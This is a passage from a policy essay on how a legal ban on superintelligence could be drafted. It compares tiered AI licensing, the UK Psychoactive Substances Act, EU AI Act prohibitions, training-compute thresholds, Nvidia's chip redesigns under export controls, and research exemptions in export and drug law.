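Only the last row is a ban, and it lasts until an international agreement lifts the cap. For the other rows, Aguirre relies on licensing and liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for the most egregious misconduct. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim the ordinary rule, under which they pay only if they were at fault, provided that an agency or an accredited auditor had approved their safety case. He defines a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that its developers specifically designed and trained it for.

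The Sanders–Casar bill would make a system unlawful if it had a single precursor trait. Aguirre's scheme would let developers train a system far better than any human at one thing without permission, if it is neither general nor autonomous. The drug-discovery model seems to fit that description, as does AlphaFold, his example of strong intelligence without generality. But he would move some especially risky uses to a higher tier, and suggests that an expert virology system should probably go there even if it is narrow and passive. The company's model might be moved there too, because it can identify poisonous compounds.

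Even if the classifier matched expert radiologists, it would be strong in only one property, so the hospital could train it freely.

The coding assistant is harder to place. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants among the "Tool AI" he wants people to keep building. An assistant that suggests one line at a time, which a programmer accepts or rejects, fits that description. But the software firm's assistant plans its own work, runs its own code, performs at an expert level and is built on a general model. By his definitions it may be strong in autonomy, intelligence and generality, in which case the firm would need approval before training it. Two products both called coding assistants, perhaps from the same company, could therefore fall at opposite ends of the table.

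His definition of autonomy has a problem that he partly acknowledges. A system counts as autonomous if someone could "easily" make it so. He gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, yet he also writes that people can turn language models into agents with wrappers, programs that feed a model's output back to it and carry out the actions it proposes. GPT-4 was not very reliable in a wrapper, which may explain his classification, but later models are better, so the same wrapper could move a newer model up a tier without any change in what its developer sells. He warns that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the other two, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. A firm could also aim to fall just short of "strong" on one property, much as American sellers designed intoxicating products around the limit in the hemp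 exemption.

### Closed lists and the Psychoactive Substances Act

A closed list of exemptions avoids arguments about words like "unable" and "strong". The United Kingdom tried one in the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. Before the Act, whenever the government banned a drug, makers of "legal highs" would slightly alter the molecule to produce one that was not on the list of controlled substances. Since May 2016 the Act has instead covered any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, unless a schedule to the Act exempts it.

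The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 exempts alcohol, nicotine and tobacco products, caffeine, medicinal products, ordinary food and drink, and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. People who make or supply any other psychoactive substance can go to prison for up to seven years, but possession for personal use is an offence only in prison. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the government's expert advisers, warned ministers in 2015 that it would be almost impossible to list every substance that deserved an exemption.

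Poppers proved them right before the Act was in force. These are alkyl nitrites, liquids whose vapour people inhale for a brief rush and to relax their muscles during sex, and they have long been popular with gay men. In January 2016 the Conservative MP Crispin Blunt told the House of Commons that he used them himself and objected to the ban. The government declined to add them to the schedule of exempt substances. In March the Advisory Council advised that the Act did not apply to them, because they widen the blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. Ministers accepted this and shops kept selling poppers. Then in 2018, in a nitrous oxide case called R v Rochester, the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect was enough. The trade lost the legal basis it had relied on, although the Act's wording had not changed.

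Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, raised the opposite problem of an exemption that seemed to cover too much. Hospitals use it as an anaesthetic, cooks use it to whip cream, and by 2016 many young people were inhaling it from balloons. In 2017 two Crown Court prosecutions of sellers collapsed over the argument that the gas was a medicinal product and therefore exempt. The Court of Appeal later rejected that argument for gas sold to people who want to get high. In November 2023 the government moved nitrous oxide into the older system as a Class C controlled drug, while still allowing legitimate uses such as catering.

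The cooks had never needed an exemption to buy gas for cream, because the Act makes supply an offence only if the supplier knows, or is reckless about, the likelihood that someone will consume the substance for its psychoactive effect. This condition protects far more lawful trade (in solvents and glues, for example) than the schedule does. A superintelligence ban could not easily use the same condition, because its supporters worry about developers who create superintelligence by accident.

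The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, published in November 2018, found that the Act had largely ended the open sale of new psychoactive substances, with 332 retailers having closed or stopped selling them. In the official crime survey for England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7% in 2015/16 to 0.4% in 2016/17, and among those aged 16 to 24 it fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. Use had already been falling before the Act, so the Act cannot account for all of the decline. Street dealers took over part of the trade, particularly in synthetic cannabinoids, and use persisted among homeless people. These figures do not count lawful products that people decided not to sell.

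The record suggests that a broad ban with a closed list of exemptions can close shops quickly, but that some AI developers would fare badly under one. Any sensible list would exempt the imaging classifier, as the UK list exempts caffeine. A drafter who had heard of drug-discovery models would list those too, though courts would still have to settle where the category ends, as they did when deciding whether laughing gas counted as a medicine. The coding assistant is in a similar position to poppers, a widely used product that officials may not want to ban but do not want to endorse by name. A new kind of harmless system would be unlawful until somebody amended the list. The Home Secretary can add substances to the UK list after consulting the Advisory Council, but new AI products appear much more often than new stimulants.

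### The EU's narrow bans

The European Union avoided most of these difficulties by banning less. Its AI Act prohibits eight practices and leaves everything else either unregulated or subject to rules short of a ban. The prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, and companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two days later the European Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines that explain the prohibitions and describe, for each one, similar conduct that is out of scope.

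| Banned practice | Lawful conduct nearby |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm | Transparent recommendations based on a user's own preferences |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm | Psychological treatment that meets medical standards, with explicit consent |
| Social scoring | A lender's credit check using relevant financial data |
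| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone | Predicting which places are likely to see crime |
| Building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping | Collecting faces to train a generator of fictitious people |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | A call centre detecting anger in its customers' voices |
| Inferring race, religion or politics from biometric data | Sorting patients' images by skin colour to help diagnose cancer |
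| Live face recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions | Checking that a traveller matches his own passport |

The ban on emotion recognition depends on the setting. A call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not in its staff's, except for medical or safety reasons. Limiting a prohibition to a field of use can work better than exempting a field, because businesses outside the prohibited field do not have to prove anything. The examples in the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word. Still, a company lawyer can rely much more on a published example that closely matches her client's product than on her own reading of the Act.

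None of the three test products falls under these prohibitions in its ordinary use. But the Commission does not treat general-purpose systems as exempt. In its guidelines, it expects providers to build in safeguards against prohibited uses they can reasonably foresee, so a company that sells a general chatbot can't rely on its customers alone to avoid those uses.

The same question arises with a newer ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment adding this ban has been in force since July 2026 and that the ban is due to apply from 2 December 2026. Many ordinary image generators could produce such pictures without safeguards. Banning every system that can make them would cover tools that illustrators use every day, while banning only systems sold for the purpose would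 miss a general generator whose developer took no precautions. A regulator can avoid that choice by looking at the developer's safeguards, but then whether the developer is acting lawfully depends on how good those safeguards are.

The Act separately exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on a system before it reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A university can therefore build an emotion-recognition system for a study, even though an employer could not lawfully use that system on its staff.

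The European exclusion for work done before a product reaches the market works because the eight prohibitions are about selling, deploying and using AI. A social-scoring model harms nobody until someone uses it, so regulators can wait until the developer tries to sell it. People who want to ban superintelligence think the danger begins during development, possibly before anyone knows what the system can do. A ban with the same exclusion would let a laboratory build a superintelligence as long as it had not yet offered it to anyone.

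## Numeric thresholds below which work is allowed

A ban on superintelligence has to apply while a system is still in development, when nobody can be sure what the finished system will do. But the developer knows roughly how much compute training will take, because chips are a large expense and have to be booked in advance. Drafters can therefore set a limit on training compute before they know anything else about a system, and the main proposals all do so.

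### How to count operations

The usual way to estimate how many operations it takes to train a language model is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. Each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program corrects the model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as the imaginary drug company's model.

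Anyone who can see the hardware can also use it to check the figure. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does up to 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training achieves half of that speed, the drug company needs a thousand H100s for about 70 days. It can work this out before it spends anything, and an inspector could later get roughly the same answer from its cloud provider's invoices. Lawyers have no comparable measurement for deciding whether the model "could lead to" superintelligence.

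A statute also has to define what counts as an operation and as training. Computers can do arithmetic on longer numbers, which is more precise, or on shorter ones, which is faster. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines an operation as a 32-bit one, although developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. If a court converted operations in proportion to the length of the numbers, the drug model would count as 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations if trained in 16-bit, but only 0.75 × 10²⁴ if trained in 8-bit, which is under that treaty's limit of 10²⁴. MIRI's definition avoids this problem by using the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. It also treats fine-tuning and large searches for the best settings as training, so a company that first trains thirty small versions to choose a design needs to know whether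 to add them to the total.

These disputes matter mainly to firms near the limit. At 3 × 10²⁴, the drug company could be wrong by a factor of three and still be under a limit of 10²⁵.

### Where three proposals draw the line

| Proposal | Free | Allowed on conditions | Forbidden | Drug model (3 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Below 10²² | 10²² to 10²⁴, with approval and monitoring | Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden without a carve-out |
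| Miotti | Below 10²¹ | 10²¹ to 10²⁴, with proof of safeguards | Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Below 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ or more, with a charter, once the pause ends | 10²⁵ or more, during the pause | Outside the pause |

The free ranges in the table are free only of the compute rules, since all three proposals also restrict some work whatever its size.

MIRI's drafters chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴, so nobody could train a new model on that scale. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers could use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list.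 They could test new training methods only below 10²², and only if the treaty's research rules allowed it.

The treaty also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half speed reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about 15 days, but need four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore break the approval rule with its own machines, but it could hardly break the ban without a much larger cluster.

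A separate cap of 10²³ operations covers post-training, which includes any training after a model's first large run and work on a model that existed before the treaty. A software firm that tunes an existing language model into a coding assistant is therefore allowed a tenth as many operations as a firm that trains a model from scratch.

Miotti uses the same upper limit but would require states to prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴, as well as their development. MIRI's draft prohibits new training but lets people keep using existing models. Under Miotti's wording, a hospital that summarizes patient notes with a model the size of GPT-4 would be breaking the law even if it had never trained a model.

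The Sanders–Casar bill sets its threshold ten times higher. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary gives no number. Because the pause would last until the new department is fully staffed, Congress could prolong it by underfunding the department. After the pause, any company that builds or sells systems of this size would need a charter.

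The drug company could train its model during the pause, but the 10²⁵ figure defines only the advanced systems that the pause and the charters cover. The permanent ban on superintelligence and the ban on precursor traits are separate, and no published account of the bill mentions a minimum size for either. The 2% risk of conviction that made the company drop the project would therefore hardly change.

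### MIRI's presumption about unauthorized work

In its treaty, MIRI defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could prove that an unfinished model meets this definition, so AI development that breaks the training limits without authorization from the treaty's technical body is presumed to aim at creating superintelligence.

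If the drug company trained its model without a carve-out, its government would have to treat the run as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the model could only rank molecules. The rule gives the company no way to show otherwise. The European Union's AI Act is softer. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that bring extra duties, but the provider may argue that its model is an exception.

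MIRI has a reason to be stricter, since the best evidence that a model is harmless comes from testing it after training, and by then a dangerous one would already exist. A developer who wants to argue that a model will be harmless has to do so before training, in an application for a carve-out. The drawback is that the rule also catches harmless projects that go over the limit by mistake, for example because the engineers restarted a failed run and forgot to count the first attempt.

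A country that copied the presumption into its criminal law might also violate its constitution. In Sandstrom v. Montana (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume the intent that a crime requires. Congress could avoid this problem by making it an offence to train a model above the limit without permission, so that prosecutors would not have to prove what the developer was trying to build.

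The presumption does not imply that a project below the limits is innocent, and the treaty's ban on research that advances towards superintelligence applies to small experiments too.

### What Nvidia did with the chip thresholds

American export controls on AI chips are the closest precedent for a numeric limit in this field. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that sellers would need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. It judged power by total processing performance, roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,840 (990 × 16). A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

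A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to fall below only one. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which had the same processing power as the restricted A100 but a slower link to other chips. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Its processing power score was more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

| Chip | Processing performance | Second measure | Sold to China without a licence |
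|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 (line: 4,800) | Link speed 600 GB/s (line: 600) | No |
| H100 | 15,840 (line: 4,800) | Link speed 900 GB/s (line: 600) | No |
| A800 | 4,992 (line: 4,800) | Link speed 400 GB/s (line: 600) | About 11 months |
| H800 | 15,840 (line: 4,800) | Link speed 400 GB/s (line: 600) | About 7 months |
| H20 | 2,368 (line: 2,400) | Performance density 2.9 (line: 3.2) | About 17 months |

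In October 2023 the department dropped link speed from the test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also set lower thresholds for chips with high performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power by combining many smaller chips. A data-centre chip scoring at least 2,400 now needed a licence if its density was 1.6 or more, and one scoring at least 1,600 needed one if its density was 3.2 or more. The department applied the rule to Nvidia's data-centre chips on 23 October, weeks ahead of schedule.

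The new thresholds also covered the GeForce RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for video games. Nvidia stopped selling it in China and, in December 2023, released a slightly slower version that scored just under 4,800.

For data centres, Nvidia designed the H20, which scored 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 line. Its density of about 2.9 was also safely below the density limit. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing power, so the revised rule limited processing power as intended. But the rule did not measure memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model for users, and the H20 could do that job well.

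The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the line, she would control the new one the next day. The government didn't require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip until April 2025, about 17 months after the revised lines took effect. Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments, though the chip had been lawful when the company made it. Three months after imposing the requirement, the government said it would grant licences.

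The January 2026 rule relaxed policy further. Chips above the 2023 thresholds still needed a licence for China, but the department would now review applications case by case, rather than presume refusal as before, if a chip scored below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which scores about the same as the H100, is below both limits. The performance threshold rose because the President's policy had changed, although the chips were as powerful as before.

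The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in April with bipartisan support, would write the 2023 thresholds into law. It would add thresholds for memory speed (1,400 gigabytes a second), link speed (1,100) and the two combined (1,700). Exceeding any one of them would require a licence, so a company could not avoid the requirement by slowing a single part of the chip. The H20's memory is nearly three times as fast as the new threshold allows. The bill excludes chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, which would exempt most gaming cards.

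However, the bill might slow corrections to the numbers. The department could not change them until two years after it had sent Congress a national AI strategy, and then only with the approval of an interagency committee and after consulting Congress. Every gap in the table closed in less than two years. The drafters seem to have expected this, because the bill also covers any chip "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a controlled one.

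It is hard to call Nvidia's sale of the A800 an abuse, since the published threshold allowed it. But chips sold under the threshold stayed in use after the gap in the rule was closed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and it released that model in December 2024, more than a year after H800 sales had stopped. DeepSeek-R1, which is above the limit in MIRI's draft, is built on V3, and copied models are even harder to recall than chips.

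### How a limit on training compute loses its force

Sellers kept the chip properties that the rule didn't measure. AI developers could get around a limit on training compute in a similar way, because they can make a model more capable without using more compute to train it.

**Better training methods.** MIRI's drafters cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations would match a run of 10²⁴ with today's methods in a little over four years, and a run of 10²⁴ would match GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ in under three. Ho and colleagues estimate that the requirement halves every 5 to 14 months, so the four years could be anywhere from just under three to nearly eight. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed that methods were improving about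 fourfold a year.

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. MIRI's drafters worry more about such jumps than about steady progress, which gives the authorities time to react. They add that approaches other than deep learning, the technique behind current AI, might need far less computation, and that no compute limit would catch them.

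Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, passes on much of the larger model's skill with very little computation. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions built s1 by tuning a Chinese open model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's models. The tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which could have done at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time, 1/400 of the amount at which MIRI's monitoring begins. s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on two sets of competition mathematics problems, but not on graduate-level science questions.

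The s1 result is easy to overstate, because the open model had already been trained with several times 10²⁴ operations and distillation usually moves a student towards its teacher's level, not far past it. Under a strict ban on new large models, distillation would spread existing skills without making the most capable system much better. But MIRI's treaty lets people keep using existing models, any of which could serve as a teacher.

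**Further training of an existing model.** A laboratory could get around a limit on each run by splitting its work. Twenty runs of 9 × 10²² operations on the same model would each stay under MIRI's post-training cap but total 1.8 × 10²⁴. Counting every operation anyone has ever used to train the model would close this gap. However, the software firm's coding assistant, which might need only 10²¹ operations of tuning, would then also be counted as using the 2 × 10²⁵ that went into a base model like GPT-4, and the firm could not lawfully tune it at all during the Sanders–Casar pause.

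Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. This protects small firms, but a ban would need a much lower fraction. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is almost 7 × 10²⁴, more than DeepSeek used for R1.

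Since OpenAI released its o-series models in 2024, developers have improved answers by letting a model reason at length before it replies, which uses computation outside training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that this trend could weaken its approach if governments delay. It says that once a system exists that is dangerous to run, governments would have to control running as well as training, which is more invasive. Aguirre's scheme already caps use at 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that cap would take about 100,000 H100s at full speed, so it would not restrict a drug company, but it also would not stop someone from running a dangerous model on a smaller scale.

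Developers now combine these methods. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and mostly weaker OpenAI model. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would therefore have treated the weaker model as the greater risk.

### Lowering the limit, and who pays for it

The simplest response to improving methods is to lower the thresholds. Miotti proposes reviewing them at least once a year and expects them to fall. An international agency would eventually adjust them.

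If Congress cut the Sanders–Casar threshold threefold each year, it would fall from 10²⁵ operations to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. The drug company's 3 × 10²⁴ operations would exceed it after about 13 months, but by then the company should be able to train an equally good model with about 10²⁴. If its methods improve as fast as everyone else's, the compute it needs for that model will stay the same proportion below the threshold.

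The company's methods might not improve that fast, though, because the threefold figure comes from language models and chemistry models may not improve at the same speed. Its engineers may also fall behind the frontier laboratories. A falling limit therefore hurts specialists first, while the laboratories that the ban is aimed at would probably adapt best. It also makes planning harder, because a project that was legal when the board approved it may be illegal by the time the data is ready. Legislators could easily fix the planning problem by publishing the schedule in advance and applying the limit in force on the day a run starts.

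Lowering a threshold is more difficult for finished models. If the ban covers possession, as Miotti's does, every cut makes some existing models unlawful, including ones that hospitals rely on. Exempting models that were lawful when trained would protect their owners but leave more capable teacher models available for distillation.

If training methods kept improving, the falling limit would eventually reach ordinary computers. An RTX 4090 at half speed does about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, and a limit that began at 10²⁴ would fall to that level in about six years. MIRI's drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that the limit can stay where it is, which puts the burden on researchers. A gaming computer can already reach Miotti's lower threshold of 10²¹.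 A hobbyist who trained a model on one RTX 4090 for nine or ten months would have to show that he was following the appropriate safeguards.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and that regulators should then use capability tests to decide what the developer may do. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, doubted in the same year that compute predicts risk well enough even for that. A filter suits a licensing law much better than a ban. If crossing the threshold leads only to a test, a badly placed threshold wastes some time and money, but if crossing it is a crime, the same mistake can send a harmless developer to prison.

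A drafter can also keep the compute threshold and add a rule, based on what a system can do, for dangerous models below it. Miotti does this by banning human-level AI, defined as AI that performs at a human level across "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", regardless of how much computation went into it. The second rule would cover a laboratory that trained such a system so efficiently that it stayed under the threshold. It would also bring back much of the doubt that the threshold had removed, because a developer using only 10²⁰ operations would again need legal advice on what counts as "a wide variety".

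## Exemptions for research and other permitted purposes

A rule based on what a system can do also covers people who build a forbidden ability to study it, such as a safety researcher who trains a small model to lie. An exemption for narrow systems may not help her, since the model could be a general-purpose chatbot, so she needs an exemption based on her research purpose.

An exemption by type of system applies no matter who holds the system, while an exemption by purpose depends on the holder's reason for having it, so a model that is lawful on a researcher's computer becomes unlawful when a fraudster copies it. An inspector can test a hospital's imaging classifier to confirm that it only labels X-rays, but can't find out why a researcher trained a model to lie by testing the model. The purpose can also change while the model stays the same, for example when a company buys the laboratory.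 People often have two purposes at once, as when a firm studies deception both because it worries about it and because customers will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't lie.

Legislators who exempt a purpose tell officials to check something that usually accompanies that purpose, such as whether the researchers will publish or who receives the information. How well the exemption works depends largely on which substitute they choose.

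### The fundamental research exclusion

American export rules treat explaining controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Without an exemption, an engineering professor might need a licence before a doctoral student from China could join her project.

The exemption goes back to NSDD-189, which President Reagan issued on 21 September 1985. This directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), responded to fears that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology, but it cited a National Academy of Sciences study that found universities were a minor source. It set a policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded university research,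 the government would have to classify it, and the funding agency would have to consider whether classification was needed before awarding the grant.

The export rules now apply the same idea. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that comes out of such research is not subject to the export rules if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion does not extend to controlled technology used in the research. If a company gives the professor a controlled chip design, the design stays controlled, and she may still need a licence to show it to her student.

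A researcher loses the exclusion if she agrees to let someone else stop her from publishing. Suppose a defence contractor offers the professor $500,000 in return for the right to approve her papers. If she signs, her results no longer count as intended for publication, and sharing them with the student in her laboratory may require a licence. The sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check that it doesn't reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave her, without affecting the exclusion. If the sponsor later gives up its right of approval, the exclusion returns. The imaginary drug company could not claim the exclusion for a model that it keeps secret, however scientific the work.

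Officials can read the professor's contract instead of trying to find out what she wants. But this also means that whoever writes the contract can prevent the exclusion from applying.

*Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a report by the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) and the Association of American Universities (AAU), counts the clauses proposed in federal awards and subcontracts that limited publication, foreign staff or access to results. Twenty universities logged 180 such clauses in the second half of 2007, compared with 138 in a similar survey four years earlier. By May 2008, according to COGR, the universities had rejected 16 of the 180, accepted 38 as proposed and negotiated acceptable wording for 84, while 42 were still pending. In the earlier survey, three quarters of the disputes took more than a month to settle.

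Most of the publication clauses reached the universities through defence contractors, who passed on terms from their own contracts. COGR and AAU suggest that some contracting officers add restrictions to protect themselves, whether or not the restrictions are appropriate. A year into one university's work, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, asked for every publication to carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information. The university's contract did not require this.

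These figures are counts of clauses, not of lost projects, and they come from institutions with a grievance. A refusal does not always end the project. MIT turned down a $6.9 million Army grant to study chemical agents, and the Army then backed down, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Universities Balking at Federal Contract Secrecy Provisions* (2006). Still, cautious officials wrote terms that cancelled a clearly worded exemption with presidential backing.

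The directive has an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can narrow the policy at any time. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum also contained a loophole for the administration. COGR reported in September 2025 that the Defense Department had reaffirmed its commitment to the directive, but *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the directive as under pressure from worries about China. One bill before Congress would deny federal money for fundamental research done jointly with certain Chinese universities, even if the researchers publish everything.

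The publication test would not work in a superintelligence ban. The 1985 policy was based on the view that open science did the country more good than harm. But publishing a method that trains the same model with a tenth of the computation would make the method more dangerous, because anyone could then use it to train that model while staying under a compute threshold.

### Security researchers and "intrusion software"

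The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members added a category called "intrusion software" to their list of controlled items, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). They were worried about companies that sold spyware to governments, some of which used it against dissidents. The definition covers software specially designed to get past a computer's monitoring or defences and then take or change data, or make a program run an outsider's instructions.

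The members controlled the products that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. This seemed to leave researchers free to share samples of it. But a researcher who finds a flaw in a program has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, or the program's maker may be unable to fix it. That explanation is arguably technology for developing intrusion software.

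In May 2015 the bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring a licence to send these items anywhere except Canada. It expected to refuse licences for products that could exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Security researchers objected that finding and reporting software flaws was their job. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence before warning a German company about a flaw in its software, and an American firm might have needed one to discuss the flaw with its own engineers in London. Google said it might have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Later that year HP withdrew as sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because complying with Japan's version of the controls was difficult. This looks like a chilling effect, since the contest existed partly to report flaws to manufacturers.

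The bureau dropped its proposal after more than 250 comments, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to reopen the text. In December 2017 they agreed to exclude technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also excluded products that only provide basic software updates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. The definition includes a purpose, but an investigator can mostly judge whether a disclosure qualifies by looking at who received it. A researcher may send her notes to the software's maker, but the exclusion does not apply if she sends them to a broker who sells flaws to spies.

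The United States did not adopt the change until October 2021. Its interim rule, in force from 7 March 2022, created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets firms send many of the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, another law-firm briefing, traces ACE to the industry's objections to the earlier proposal. The exception does not cover an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer without its owner's permission.

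Within three months the bureau had to correct the new system. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) explains that the final rule of 26 May 2022 added the same restriction to an older exception for encryption products, because sellers of hacking tools that also used encryption might have relied on that exception when ACE did not cover them. The final rule also tightened the terms for some government users in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for "Cybersecurity Items"* (2022).

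It is hard to tell whether the fix worked. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes ACE as highly fact-specific and useful for only a narrow subset of exports, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* says the rule adds considerable complexity for the security community. Both firms sell advice on such rules, and both were forecasting, since they wrote before the rule took effect.

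The new rule provoked far less protest than there was in 2015, which is some evidence that the exclusions cover the work researchers cared about most. But researchers who had quietly stopped sharing flaws abroad would not have protested either. Comparing the number of flaws reported across borders before and after March 2022 would provide far better evidence.

There is also little sign that the controls did much against spyware. In November 2021 the Commerce Department restricted exports to NSO Group and Candiru, two Israeli spyware companies, by putting them on a blacklist, which did not require defining intrusion software.

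### Research on Schedule I drugs

The US Controlled Substances Act puts a drug in Schedule I, the most restricted class, if it has a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Heroin, LSD and psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) have long been in Schedule I. Scientists may study these drugs only after registering with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

The applicant submits a protocol that states the study's purpose, the amount of the drug, its source and how it will be stored. The Department of Health and Human Services judges the applicant's competence and the study's merit, while the DEA checks the security. An applicant could still lie about the purpose, but a laboratory allowed to hold only two grams in a locked safe can't supply many drug users.

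This process can be slow. Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration, though these were bad cases and the average wait is probably shorter. In the United Kingdom, which has a similar class, David Nutt of Imperial College London said that 32 months passed between winning a grant to test psilocybin on patients with depression and giving the first patient a dose. Each dose cost £1,500, and he thought it might have cost £30 without the restrictions. Some of the delay came from manufacturing the drug to medical standards and getting ethical approval, which a trial of a less restricted drug would also have needed.

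The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, broadened the ban and sped up the research exemption. Traffickers had been altering the fentanyl molecule to make new versions, so since 2018 a temporary order had put almost every close chemical relative in Schedule I. The Act made this permanent. The class includes compounds nobody has studied, some of which may be harmless or useful. Government scientists tested a few dozen and found that at least one seemed to block opioids, as the overdose remedy naloxone does.

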